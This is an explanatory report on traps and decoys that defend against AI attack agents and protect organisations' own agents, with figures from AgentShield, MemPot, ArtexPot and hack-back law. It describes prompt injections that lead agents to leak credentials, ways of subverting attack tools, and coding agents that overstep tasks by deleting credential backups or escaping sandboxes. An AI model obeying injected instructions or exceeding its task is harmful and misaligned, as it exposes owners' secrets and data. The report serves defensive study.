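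An agent that recognises this kind of condition can skip all code behind similar conditions, but then it will miss any real flaws there. This is the best evidence that a decoy can keep working after the attacker knows about it. However, the agents had fixed budgets, and an attacker with more money can check more suspicions. An attacker with an older copy of the program could also compare the versions to see what the defender had added. The method also does not protect against the use of a stolen password.

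#### Changing the decoys

Training an attacking agent on published traps helps it less if the next trap looks different. *PHANTOM* generates false credentials to fit a particular organisation, using details such as its naming habits. Models acting as scanners flagged 13% of these as false, compared with 39.1% of credentials made from a template. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* uses a program that learns which characters tend to follow one another in real credentials and generates decoys with the same patterns. The program adds random noise to what it learns, to limit how much the decoys can reveal about any one real credential.

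AI also makes new traps easier to design. Pasquini and colleagues use agents to build traps, test them on attacking agents and revise them based on what the attackers did. Attackers can automate their work too, but they have to prepare for traps they haven't seen.

A defender can also change how the real systems look. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick et al., 2017) describes a 2011 model by Carroll and Grosu in which the defender can disguise honeypots as real systems and real systems as honeypots. In this model, the defender never gains by letting a system's appearance reveal what it is. If agents learn to avoid machines with the known signs of a honeypot, a defender could put those signs on the machines that matter most. Tracebit's false test report used much the same idea, though it helped Astra.

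#### Misleading the attacker's judge

Most defences refuse a request once they detect an attack, so the attacker learns that the attempt failed. In *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, Soosahabi and Namsani (2026) work out what happens when the defence gives a plausible but useless answer instead. They study automated jailbreaking, in which one model writes many prompts to get forbidden material out of a target, a second model judges the replies, and a person checks the few most promising.

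Suppose 4% of attempts get past the defence and the judge correctly marks them as successes. If the defence refuses the rest, the judge can easily discard them. After 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98%, and it approaches certainty as attempts continue.

Now suppose the defence answers the attempts it detects with misleading replies, and the judge wrongly accepts those replies as successes in another 46% of attempts. Only 4 in every 50 apparent successes are then real, so a person who checks one has an 8% chance of finding a real success, however many attempts the machine has made. Checking five raises the chance to about 34%. The attacker can still find a real success by checking many more, but that takes human time, which automation was meant to save.

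In tests with 50 forbidden requests, an attack program called GPTFuzz succeeded ten times against each of two target models when the defence refused the requests. When the defence gave misleading replies instead, GPTFuzz succeeded once against one model and never against the other. A second program, PAIR, fell from five successes against each model to none. Both programs usually stopped early because their judges, the components that decide whether an attack has worked, had counted a misleading reply as a success. The target models were old and small, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. Attackers can make the judge stricter, but a stricter judge also rejects more real successes.

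Soosahabi and Namsani caution that this may not work where an attacker can verify success directly, for example by obtaining a key. An intruder who tries an administrator key soon learns whether it grants access, though trying a false one raises the alert. Stolen data is harder to verify, because invented customer records may look as convincing as real ones. ARTEX, for example, reported planted secrets as genuine.

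Better models therefore threaten deception most where they make silent checks easier. An agent that can easily read a company's email and logs may notice that nobody has ever used a certain password. If that cut the cost of the check in Gans's example from 1.2 to 0.12, the intruder would start checking once 2% of the keys were decoys. Defenders can respond by giving decoys a believable history, or by planting them where the intruder has little to compare them with. Honeypots that anyone can download and study will probably stop fooling intruders much sooner than false keys that an intruder can test only by using them.

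## How do traps protect an organisation's own AI agents?

Unlike an attacker's agent, which may have instructions for spotting decoys, an organisation's own agent normally has none, because the organisation writes its instructions and an outsider who hijacks it controls only some of the text it reads. The defender can therefore put traps where outsiders seldom look, such as the agent's list of tools or its stored memory, and can stop the agent directly when it triggers one.

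### How a trusted agent goes wrong

Some software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, use AI agents to review proposed changes. Microsoft points out that the machine running such an agent may hold cloud credentials, keys to outside services and tokens for publishing software. The agent also reads each change's title, description and comments, which a stranger may have written if the project is public.

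Suppose a stranger's description contains a hidden instruction to copy the credentials into a review comment. If the agent obeys, it reads the credentials and posts the comment using permissions it already has. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) similarly warns that injected instructions can steer an agent without violating access controls.

Least privilege limits the damage an agent can do, but organisations keep giving agents more access because agents with more access are more useful. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access had since become routine.

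Agents can also go wrong without an injection. *Honeypots for AI Agents*, by obormot, describes agents that pick up stray credentials while gathering information for a legitimate task, and agents with a tampered model or harness. Like hijacked agents, these agents use things nobody told them to use. A defender who plants false credentials doesn't have to define normal behaviour, which is difficult for an agent that does many kinds of work.

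### Traps among the agent's tools

*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, May 2026) describes a system that checks every tool call before it runs. The system adds three fake tools to the agent's real ones, with names such as `export_all_user_data` and `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server`, that only return an error and raise an alarm. An agent asked to send $50 to Alice already has a payment tool and no use for one that sends data to an attacker. But if the agent receives an injected instruction to send every customer record elsewhere, the fake tool looks like the quickest way to do it.

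AgentShield also plants five false credentials and searches the agent's outgoing tool calls for them. Finally, it compares the values in each call with a list of approved ones, so a payment to an unknown bank account or an email to an unfamiliar domain raises an alarm. The list contains nothing false, so although Rassul and Rashid count it as a trap, this report classes the check as prevention if it blocks the call and passive detection if it only reports the call.

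The researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates agents doing banking, messaging, travel and office work and hides injections in the data they read. They ran 128 attacks in each of the four settings, or 512 runs per model:

| Model | Runs with an alarm | Alarms from fake tools | Alarms from the approved list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 15 | 120 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.5% | 59 | 127 |
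| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | 0 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.8% | 8 | 106 |

These rates look low because the models ignored most of the injections, which left nothing to detect. When GPT-4o-mini carried out an attack, AgentShield raised an alarm in 117 of 129 cases, or 90.7%. With GPT-5-mini, it raised an alarm in all 125 cases. The other two models carried out too few attacks for a useful estimate.

But the paper's figures don't fit together well. In a separate comparison, GPT-5-mini carried out none of the attacks in 512 undefended runs, which is hard to reconcile with the 125 successful attacks. The alarms in the table's last two columns also fall short of the totals. The 90.7% and 100% figures are therefore rough at best.

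About 85% of the alarms in those two columns came from the approved list, so the test is stronger evidence for the list than for the decoys. Such a list suits an agent that pays a few known suppliers. It would be harder to maintain for a coding agent that visits new websites and installs new software every day, and fake tools might matter more for that kind of agent.

The false credentials caught some attacks aimed specifically at stealing credentials, but they raised no alarms in the main test because the agents never opened the files that contained them. In a replay of tests in deliberately weak sandboxes, honeytokens would have interrupted 93% of recorded escapes, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes* (2026), which reports on Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026).

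#### False alarms and languages

To test for false alarms, Rassul and Rashid ran GPT-4o-mini five times on each of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, with no attacks. None of the 485 runs raised an alarm. They calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 0.79%, which would mean about 40 false alarms a day at 5,000 daily sessions. Repeating a task adds less evidence than trying a new one, and if the repeats added nothing, the upper limit would be nearer 4%.

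The attacks were in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mixture of English and Kurdish. With GPT-4o-mini, AgentShield raised an alarm for 45.3% of the English attacks and 34.4% of the Kurdish ones. The paper gives the gap as 6.4 percentage points, but its table implies 10.9. For Llama and DeepSeek, the gap was only about two points. These percentages include attacks that the model ignored, so a lower figure for Kurdish may just mean that the model obeyed fewer Kurdish instructions.

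#### Attackers who know about the traps

The researchers also wrote 48 attacks to simulate attackers who knew something about AgentShield, from the fact that it existed to every detail of its three layers. They ran each attack three times in each of three languages on all four models.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Successful attacks that raised no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 0 |
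| GPT-5-mini | 0 | not applicable |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 2 |

The paper reports that no attack evaded detection on commercial models. That result is based entirely on 43 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini, so the true evasion rate could be as high as about 7%. The seven evasions on the other models came from two gaps in the list of approved values that look easy to close.

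Some of the attacks told the agent that a particular tool was a trap, but agents in these tests still called fake tools 87 times. Newer models may follow such a warning more reliably. An attacker can also avoid every layer by making the agent do only the kinds of things it normally does. For example, an injection could make the agent send a confidential file to a contact on the approved list.

### Comparison with filters

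AgentShield inspects what an agent tries to do, whereas a filter inspects the text the agent reads. This matters because the same words can be harmless or hostile depending on where they come from. "Transfer $500 to this account" is an ordinary instruction when the user gives it, but an attack when it appears in a stranger's email.

*AgentShield* compares two ready-made filters on 284 attacks and 177 harmless texts:

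| Filter | Texts flagged | English | Kurdish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | Attacks | 44.6% | 97.6% | 74.4% |
| | Harmless texts | 2.1% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Meta Prompt-Guard-2 | Attacks | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| | Harmless texts | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ProtectAI's filter flagged nearly everything in Kurdish, so its alarms there carried no information. Meta's missed almost every attack in every language.

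A filter can do much better on obvious injections than on subtle ones. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested a set of text patterns on 8,276 attacks from three outside benchmarks. The patterns caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler ones. A second detector, which compares new text with known attacks, caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none after the attacker reworded them to evade it. Munirathinam has since added fake tools to the same software but has not yet benchmarked them.

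Unlike traps, filters can remove hostile text before the agent obeys it. They might also catch an injection that sends a file to an approved contact, since they don't depend on the action looking unusual. An organisation can use both, and AgentShield adds little overhead because it takes under 50 milliseconds per tool call and needs no second model.

### Traps in an agent's memory

An agent can also leak data while working as intended. Many agents keep a memory of documents and past conversations, which they search before answering. A hostile user can ask a long series of harmless-looking questions and piece together the memory's contents from the replies. *MemPot* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) plants trap documents in the memory to detect such users.

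The memory's search program turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and returns the few entries whose numbers are closest to the question's. For each trap, the researchers choose a list of numbers close to those of attackers' questions and far from those of ordinary ones. A language model then writes a document to match each list. Ordinary users will sometimes retrieve a trap too, so automatic scoring favours readable, factual text that reveals nothing private.

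#### How the evidence adds up

A single retrieved trap is weak evidence of an attack, so the system keeps a score for each user. It uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test to decide whether the user is an attacker. After each question, it divides the probability of the result for an attacker by the probability for an ordinary user, and adds the natural logarithm of that ratio to the score.

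Suppose an attacker's question retrieves a trap with probability 0.6 and an ordinary user's with probability 0.05. The changes are:

- trap retrieved: ln(0.6/0.05) = ln 12 ≈ 2.48
- no trap retrieved: ln(0.4/0.95) ≈ −0.86

The defender chooses two error rates, α for wrongly accusing an ordinary user and β for missing an attacker. Under Wald's approximate rule, the defender raises the alarm when the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and treats the user as harmless when it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). If α is 1% and β is 5%, these thresholds are about 4.55 and −2.99.

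If a user's first two questions both retrieve traps, the score reaches about 4.97, which is enough for an alarm. This would happen with an ordinary user only once in 400 times. If a question that retrieves no trap comes between the two, the score reaches only about 4.1 and the system waits for more evidence. If the first four questions retrieve no traps, the score falls to −3.46 and the system treats the user as harmless.

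If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, a 1% error rate (α) means accusing about ten ordinary users for each attacker caught. Lowering α to 0.01% raises the threshold only to 9.16, which an attacker reaches after four traps in a row. This requires two more retrievals but cuts false alarms a hundredfold, so about 90% of alarms are true.

#### What MemPot detected

In practice, the defender doesn't know these probabilities, so the researchers estimated each change from how many trap and ordinary documents appeared in the search result. Traps made up 2% of the two document collections tested and 4% of two agents' records of past work. The hardest attack to detect was IKEA, which uses natural-sounding questions. On a collection of medical conversations, MemPot caught 42% of IKEA attacks when allowed to wrongly accuse 1% of ordinary users, and 91% when allowed 10%. A detector that judged each question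 separately caught none at the 1% limit and 2% at the 10% limit.

MemPot caught the two other attacks on document collections at least 96% of the time, with 1% false alarms. It needed nine questions on average to detect IKEA on the medical collection. By then, an attacker retrieving four documents per question could have obtained up to 36 of about 20,000 entries.

The traps did little harm to ordinary work. The success rate of an online shopping agent fell from 44.6% to 43.8%.

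*MemPot* appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but it tested the defence only against attackers who knew nothing about it. The researchers trained the traps on examples of the same attacks they later tested, and used language models to simulate ordinary users. Real customers might ask more unusual questions and retrieve more traps. An attacker might also divide the questions among several accounts, so that no account's score rose high enough to be flagged.

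### When a harmless agent touches a decoy

AgentShield's 485 harmless runs included no files that a thorough agent might open by mistake. Coding agents work in messier surroundings. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a folder containing rubbish, project files and the only backup of a set of production credentials. Three of the four coding agents asked to tidy the folder deleted the backup.

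Their benchmark has 500 such scenarios, none of which contains an attack. An agent counts as overeager if it changes something outside its task or reads sensitive places such as stored login keys. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI were overeager in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which stops to ask the user for permission, was overeager in 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, so the harness can matter more than the model.

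The scenarios deliberately tempt the agent, so these aren't rates for everyday work. But based on these results, a company's agents will probably touch decoys sometimes. In one example from *SNARE* (2026), a related benchmark, all four combinations of agent and model leaked production credentials during a routine data migration.

Passive detection has the same difficulty. Sophos found that coding agents on its customers' computers set off rules written for human attackers, partly because the agents try other approaches when something fails. The Hacker News (2026) gives the example of the coding tool Cursor, which added a script that would run every time the computer started.

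An alert can be a true positive even when there is no attacker. An agent that logs in with a decoy key has exceeded its task, whether or not someone hijacked it, and the company has good reason to find out why. It can check the agent's record for hostile text that came before the login. Even a harmless alert can be useful because, as obormot observes, it shows what agents try to access and therefore which permissions need tightening.

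Telling an agent what it may touch can reduce accidents. In one set of 76 scenarios, Qu and colleagues found that removing this information raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's overeager rate in Claude Code from 3.9% to 15.8%. The effect may be smaller in general. With another model, removing the information raised the rate by 17.1 percentage points in those scenarios but by only 2.6 in a more varied set.

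A company could tell its agents which files are decoys, but a hijacked agent could then avoid them. Keeping the list of decoys in the alerting software is safer, though it leaves more alerts to sort through.

### What a wrongly halted task costs

An automatic halt stops a hijacked agent within seconds, but it also stops harmless ones. In an earlier example, a company's agents caused about 1,800 false alerts and two real ones a year. Suppose each wrong halt wastes $50 of an employee's time and each correct halt prevents $50,000 of damage. Halting the agent on every alert would cost about $90,000 a year and save $100,000, which is barely worthwhile.

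If a wrong halt costs *F* and a correct one saves *S*, halting saves money on average when the share of alerts that are real exceeds *F*/(*F* + *S*). With the figures above, that threshold is about one alert in 1,000. If the halt interrupts a database migration and somebody spends a day repairing the half-changed data, *F* might be $500. The threshold then rises to about one in 100, and the company would lose money by halting every task automatically.

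The company can lower *F* by holding only the suspicious action. A payment to an unfamiliar account can usually wait ten minutes while somebody checks it, and the agent can continue the rest of the task. Ending the whole session makes more sense when the agent has tried a false administrator key, because few legitimate tasks would lead to that.

Automatic halts also give outsiders a way to disrupt work. Someone who learns the name of a fake tool could plant an instruction on a web page telling agents to call it, to stop every agent that obeys. Changing the names periodically would make this harder, and holding only the call to the fake tool would let the agent continue its task.

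## May a defender strike back, and whom else can traps harm?

A company can halt its own agent because it controls the machine the agent runs on. An outsider's agent runs on somebody else's machine, and the law on traps depends largely on whether the defender's action reaches that machine. In order of reach, the possible responses are:

| Response | Where it takes effect |
|---|---|
| An alert | On the defender's own systems |
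| A false reply, such as an invented customer record | On the defender's systems, though the attacker may act on it later |
| Text that halts the agent | In the attacker's model, which runs on the attacker's machine or a provider's |
| Code that runs on the attacker's machine | On that machine, whoever owns it |

Halting text is the hardest to classify. It stays on the defender's server until an intruder requests it, but it is meant to change what a program somewhere else does.

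### Running code on the attacker's machine

Attack agents routinely download their target's files, unpack its backups and try out its programs. Any of these steps can run code the defender prepared, which gives the defender access to the environment where the agent works. Pasquini and colleagues built a version of this trap into Mantis, and Ayzenshteyn and colleagues included it among their techniques. Research from 2026 shows that the trap can work without prompt injection.

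In November the security company NebuSec published ArtexPot, seven decoy web services that target the AI attack tool ARTEX. Each decoy offers the agent bait, such as working credentials, that runs NebuSec's code when the agent handles it in the usual way. According to The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026), the first six decoys ran code inside ARTEX's container (a partly isolated environment for programs) in 33 of 36 laboratory runs, once within 27 seconds. The seventh, which NebuSec added later, worked in all eight of its runs. NebuSec also tried injecting prompts that gave the agent direct instructions, but the agent downloaded seven of the eight and acted on none of them.

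*ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) explains that NebuSec counted a run as a success only if four test programs finished running. In the version of ARTEX NebuSec tested, the container also held the operator's key for the AI model, the database login and the key that protects the control console, so a defender who got in could have taken all three. NebuSec didn't show a way from the container to the rest of the operator's machine.

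The 36 runs tested each of two models three times on each decoy. NebuSec chose the decoys after studying this one version of the tool, but criminals use many modified copies, so the success rate against real attackers could be much lower.

A Danish security company, Baldur, got a similar result in a single run with another model. The agent refused to run a remote script until a series of misleading error messages made doing so look like ordinary troubleshooting. *ARTEX, go hack yourself* (Joensen, 2026) describes a milder trap, in which Baldur published a false address for one of its own web domains that sent visitors back to their own machines. ARTEX found the address and began attacking itself.

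Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, studied 12 other attack tools, using seven models. They ran their own code in the environment where each tool executes its commands, and in ten cases went on to compromise the operator's machine. These figures measure the researchers' own attacks, not the performance of BlackSea, a free deception system for defenders that they built from the same ways of manipulating agents.

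Striking back will probably work best against careless attackers, because a careful one can close most of these openings by running commands in a disposable container that holds no secrets and has little network access. For two of the 12 tools, the researchers couldn't reliably reach the operator's machine. One of the two was STRIX, the most popular of the 12 on GitHub, and they found no reliable way to steal its secrets either.

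### What the law settles

The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. It is also a crime to knowingly send a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally cause damage without authorisation. The Act covers practically any computer connected to the internet, including many abroad. It exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not victims who strike back.

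A company that runs code on an attacker's machine to read or delete files there is therefore very likely breaking the law. In its 2018 guidance for victims of cyber incidents, the Justice Department advises against accessing or damaging a system that appears to be involved in an attack, because doing so is probably illegal whatever the motive. A defender's argument that the attacker chose to download and run the file looks weak, since any criminal who hides malware in a download could say the same.

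Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 leads to much the same result. Section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that are intended to impair a computer's operation or that recklessly risk impairing it, even temporarily. Under section 17, permission has to come from somebody entitled to control the computer. An intruder who breaks into a company's systems does not thereby give the company permission to access or impair the intruder's machine.

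Neither Act contains a self-defence exception for private victims. A defendant could still plead a general defence such as necessity, but no court in either country appears to have accepted one for hacking back. The attacker's machine may also be in a third country with its own laws. According to David, NebuSec itself warns that unauthorised hacking back is illegal in many jurisdictions.

US Representative Tom Graves tried to change this with the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which he introduced in 2017 and again in 2019. It would have given a victim a defence against criminal charges for entering an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt a continuing attack or watch how the attacker worked. It would have required the victim to notify the FBI first, and barred the victim from destroying other people's data or gaining remote access to an intermediary's machine. Anyone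 the victim harmed could still have sued. Neither version reached a vote of the full House. A 2021 Senate bill would have required only a study of the idea, and Congress didn't pass that either.

A bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in August 2025 would let the president issue letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave to privateers, against criminal groups involved in cybercrime. Only licence holders would gain power to act, so an ordinary company would still have to call the authorities.

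Official proposals elsewhere have also stopped short of letting victims hack back. In December 2025 Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a legal defence for researchers who find and report security flaws. That would not cover breaking into an attacker's machine. Japan's active cyber defence law gives its powers to the police and the armed forces.

### What no court has tested

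Alerts and false replies are fairly safe legally, because a company may generally put what it likes on its own systems. Privacy law can limit what it records about visitors and how long it keeps the records. American entrapment law doesn't make a private company's honeypot illegal, because entrapment is a defence for somebody whom the government induced to commit a crime.

No court appears to have decided whether a defender may leave text on its own server that stops an intruder's model. The defender has a good argument that it never accessed the attacker's machine, because the intruder requested the file and the intruder's own harness passed it to the model.

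A prosecutor or an aggrieved operator could answer that the American Act covers sending "information" and "command" as well as programs, and that its definition of damage includes making a program less available. An agent that stops mid-task has arguably become less available. Under the British Act, the question would be whether writing a file on one's own server is an unauthorised act "in relation to a computer" that belongs to somebody else. Existing decisions deal with ordinary software and give little guidance on a program that stops because it read a sentence.

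The content of the text would probably matter. A note that the owner forbids security testing is close to a sign on a gate. An instruction to end the task goes further but leaves the attacker's files alone. Telling the agent to delete its operator's files or open a connection for the defender is much closer to hack-back, because the defender would be using the model to do what the law forbids them to do directly. Joensen's false address falls somewhere in between, because he changed only a record for his own domain but expected the attacker's tool to attack the machine it was running on.

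The decoy documents described earlier, which contact the defender's server when somebody opens them, raise a similar question because the thief may open them on their own computer. The Graves bill would have expressly permitted such code if it only reported identifying information and didn't damage the thief's computer or open a way into it. Its sponsors evidently thought existing law left some doubt about whether such code was legal.

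### Arguments for striking back

Supporters of striking back can argue that other measures have done little to stop attack tools from spreading. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the tool was removed from GitHub. A victim who calls the police may wait weeks for another country to cooperate, while some ARTEX intrusions take less than three hours.

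Access to the attacker's container could help identify the attacker. A key for a commercial AI model belongs to an account, and the model's provider can check who opened and paid for that account. The defender might also find its stolen data in the container and delete it. In one set of attacks, intruders using ARTEX copied the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial firms, so deleting a copy early could help many people. Attackers who expected their credentials to be stolen might also choose their targets more carefully, or give up.

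A defender can get some of these benefits without entering anybody's machine. A shibboleth trap can often show which provider to contact. Cutting an intruder off from the defender's own systems is at least as fast as striking back, as Ghifiardi's automatic block showed. Deleting stolen data helps only if the attacker hasn't copied it elsewhere, which the defender usually can't know. Deterrence looks like the weakest argument, because an attacker can easily move an agent into a disposable container.

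### Arguments against

The machine a defender strikes back at may not belong to the attacker. *Artex AI attack consoles* (Alum, 2026) reports that the internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 exposed consoles, many on rented hosting. Damage to a rented server can affect the hosting company or its other customers. Criminals also launch attacks from computers they have broken into. If a hospital's server is attacking a bank without the hospital's knowledge, and the bank's code shuts the server down, this harms the hospital, which may then sue the bank.

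Defenders also often don't know who is attacking them. Hugging Face did not learn that its intruder was OpenAI's test agent until days after it announced the break-in, as McKerchar recounts in *When the attacker is an AI agent*. If Hugging Face had planted code that wiped any machine it reached, the code might have damaged a research network whose owner was willing to help and destroyed records that investigators later needed.

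Escalation is harder to judge because nobody has a good record of how governments respond to private retaliation. Microsoft has identified both criminals and state-sponsored groups among ARTEX's users, so a company can't tell from the tool alone which kind of attacker it faces. A company that damages a foreign intelligence service's server may draw a stronger attack, and the foreign government may assume that the company acted on behalf of its home government.

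A captured attack tool can also endanger bystanders. Pasquini and colleagues found that anyone who took control of one of their 12 attack tools could direct it at targets of their choice. A mistake in the defender's code, or a third party who found the same way in, could turn the tool on someone uninvolved in the dispute.

On this evidence, the case against private hack-back is considerably stronger than the case for it. The main practical advantage of hacking back is that the defender may be able to collect evidence from inside the attacker's environment, but police with a warrant can do that with less risk to everybody else.

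### Who else can set off a trap

ARTEX is a security testing tool, and some of its users have permission from the companies they attack. So do some users of the tools that Pasquini and colleagues broke into, which they expect more organisations to build into their regular security work. If a defender's trap runs code on a tester's machine, it could expose the tester's credentials and confidential findings about other clients. Text that halts an agent does harm that is harder to notice. A tester's agent might stop early and report that it found nothing, so the client would not learn about real flaws.

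Testers can also end up on the wrong company's systems. Joensen gives the example of a client's old address record that now leads to another company. In his tests, ARTEX also started reasoning about companies that only resembled the target. According to The Hacker News, a code review by Café Security Research found that ARTEX applies its limits on permitted targets to its own records but doesn't enforce them on the commands its agents run. A tester who sets the right limits may therefore still reach another company's trap.

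Search crawlers follow links without hostile purpose. If a crawler copies a decoy page, a false login form or an invented fact may appear in search results. Correcting this can take a long time, since most of the chatbots that Seiden and colleagues traced kept repeating details from sites that had gone offline. If a company plants a false notice about a security flaw on its public website, a chatbot could repeat it to customers.

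AI assistants that act for ordinary users face a similar risk. A blind customer might ask an agent to renew an insurance policy. The agent, which reads the page's code, could find a link that sighted visitors can't see and follow it into a decoy. If the decoy contained an instruction to stop, the agent would leave the renewal unfinished. Text on a forbidden subject could be worse, since the model's provider might record it against the customer's account. Some screen readers will also read hidden text aloud to people unless the page's code prevents it.

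An employee who finds a false key may try it to fix something or to see whether it is still dangerous. During an outage, an engineer could lose several minutes on a fake login. A volunteer who finds the key in public code might test it before warning the company. All of them trigger the same alert as a thief, so it is reasonable to start by asking a quick question. A trap that runs code would make the company an intruder on the employee's or volunteer's laptop.

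### Designs that reduce the harm

Whether a trap harms bystanders probably depends most on where the defender puts it. A customer's agent may read a public page, but it has no reason to log in to an internal server with a stolen password. Mantis holds back its injection until a visitor has exploited a decoy, which spares nearly everyone who arrives by accident, though not an authorised tester. On a public website, a defender can list decoy pages in robots.txt, the file that lists where crawlers should not go. Well-behaved crawlers will then stay away, and a visitor that ignores the file becomes more suspicious. But some harmless agents ignore it too, so a visit should lead only to an alert or a closer look.

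The defender can also respond more strongly as the evidence grows, as an organisation can with its own agents. Raising an alert or ending a session affects only the defender's own systems, and the defender can restore access if the visitor turns out to be an employee or a tester. False statements in a trap should concern only invented systems, and false addresses should never lead to a real outsider. A version of Joensen's trick that pointed to another company's address could redirect the attack to that company.

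The company can give testers accounts that its alerting software recognises. It can also run some tests on a copy of the system that has no halting text, so that the traps don't hide real flaws. Once a trap has cut somebody off, it can show a contact address and a reference number. This reveals the trap, but only after the person has been cut off, and it lets a tester who strayed onto the wrong company's system explain what happened.

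NebuSec limited its own public honeypot to collecting basic information and then disconnecting from the visitor's machine, which greatly reduces what can go wrong. But if collecting the information involves running code on that machine, even a brief connection may be unauthorised access, so anyone who copies the design should get legal advice before putting it on the internet.

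## How should a defender divide effort among the three approaches?

A defender has limited staff time, so planting decoys leaves less time for patching. The table compares what each approach offers for the effort it takes.

| | Prevention | Passive detection | Active defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the attacker | Needs a way in that the defender can find and close | Leaves records that differ from ordinary work | Has to explore, and can't cheaply tell decoys from real resources |
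| What it stops or catches | Anyone who depends on a closed route | Recorded activity that matches a rule or looks unusual, including past activity | Anyone who touches a decoy, even with a valid login |
| What it misses | Unknown flaws and routes the business must leave open | Hostile activity that looks normal | Intruders who go straight to their target or spot the decoy first |
| False positives | Blocks some legitimate work | Often many | Few for false keys, more where the company's own agents read everything |
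| Running cost | Constant patching and reviews of access rights | Storing logs, tuning rules and reading alerts | Low for a few false keys, high for honeypots and elaborate traps |
| How it fails | The intruder gets in and no alert follows | Staff overlook the real alert or rank it too low | The decoys stay silent during an attack, or a trap halts legitimate work |

These weaknesses differ enough that one approach can often compensate for another's. Vectra AI's *AWS Compromised by AI Agents in Minutes* describes an intrusion in which every request carried valid credentials, so the login checks accepted them. Vectra AI, which sells monitoring, concludes that the attacker's behaviour was the "only reliable signal". A false key could have provided another signal if the attacker had tried to use it.

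### What an alert is worth

A simple model shows how the approaches interact. Let *a* be the chance that an attack gets past prevention, *d* the chance that a tripwire fires before any serious damage, and *r* the chance that the defender then contains the intruder within the lead time. The decoys prevent a loss only if the tripwire fires and the defender contains the intruder, which has probability *dr*. So:

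chance of loss = *a*(1 − *dr*)

| Situation | *a* | *d* | *r* | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 0.2 | 0 | any | 20% |
| Decoys, slow response | 0.2 | 0.959 | 0.2 | 16% |
| Decoys, slow response, half as many break-ins | 0.1 | 0.959 | 0.2 | 8% |
| Decoys, fast response | 0.2 | 0.959 | 0.9 | 2.7% |
| Badly placed decoys, fast response | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% |

Only the 0.959 was measured, in Tracebit's June test, and it is probably too high for most companies. The 0.4 and the values of *a* and *r* are assumptions.

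If the defender usually responds too late, even decoys that detect almost every intruder only reduce the chance of loss from 20% to 16%. In this model, adding decoys reduces the chance of loss by the same amount as preventing a fraction *dr* of the break-ins. That fraction is 19% with the slow response and 86% with the fast one. A team that can't respond quickly would therefore do about as well without decoys if the same effort could prevent a fifth of break-ins.

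The model can also help compare budgets. If a successful attack would cost the company $1 million, raising *r* from 0.2 to 0.9 saves an average of about $134,000 per attempted attack, while halving *a* saves about $81,000. Once *r* is 0.9, halving *a* saves only about $14,000 more. These savings depend on the high value of *d*, though. With *d* at 0.4, raising *r* saves $56,000 and halving *a* saves $92,000, so a company that isn't confident in its decoys should put prevention first.

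Passive detection also matters most when decoys are badly placed. Suppose monitoring independently raises a timely alert for half of all intruders, and staff take it as seriously as a decoy's alert. With well-placed decoys, adding monitoring raises the chance that at least one alarm works only from 96% to 98%. With badly placed decoys, it raises that chance from 40% to 70% and, if the response is fast, cuts the chance of loss from 13% to about 7%.

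The calculation treats *a*, *d* and *r* as independent, which is doubtful. An attacker skilled enough to get past good prevention may also be good at avoiding decoys, so *d* may fall as prevention improves. But some work, such as deleting spare administrator keys, improves both prevention and *d*.

### Containing an intruder within minutes

Half of the lead times in Tracebit's test were under eight minutes. A defender who always needed eight minutes to contain an intruder would therefore have an *r* of about 0.5 and a 10% chance of loss with well-placed decoys. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* reports a real attack in November 2025, in which an intruder found test credentials in a public storage folder and had full control of a company's cloud account eight minutes later.

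An engineer woken by an alert might need five minutes to reach a computer, five to understand the alert and a few more to cancel the right credentials. An automatic rule can cancel them within seconds of receiving the alert. Automation is therefore the most promising way to raise *r*, although a rule can't act until the alert arrives from the cloud provider's log.

Automatic responses also create risks that the model leaves out. A rule that disables any account touching a decoy might disable the account that runs the payroll. An intruder who recognises a decoy could touch it with an administrator's stolen login to lock that administrator out during the attack. In a water plant, disconnecting the computer that controls a pump could do more damage than the intruder would.

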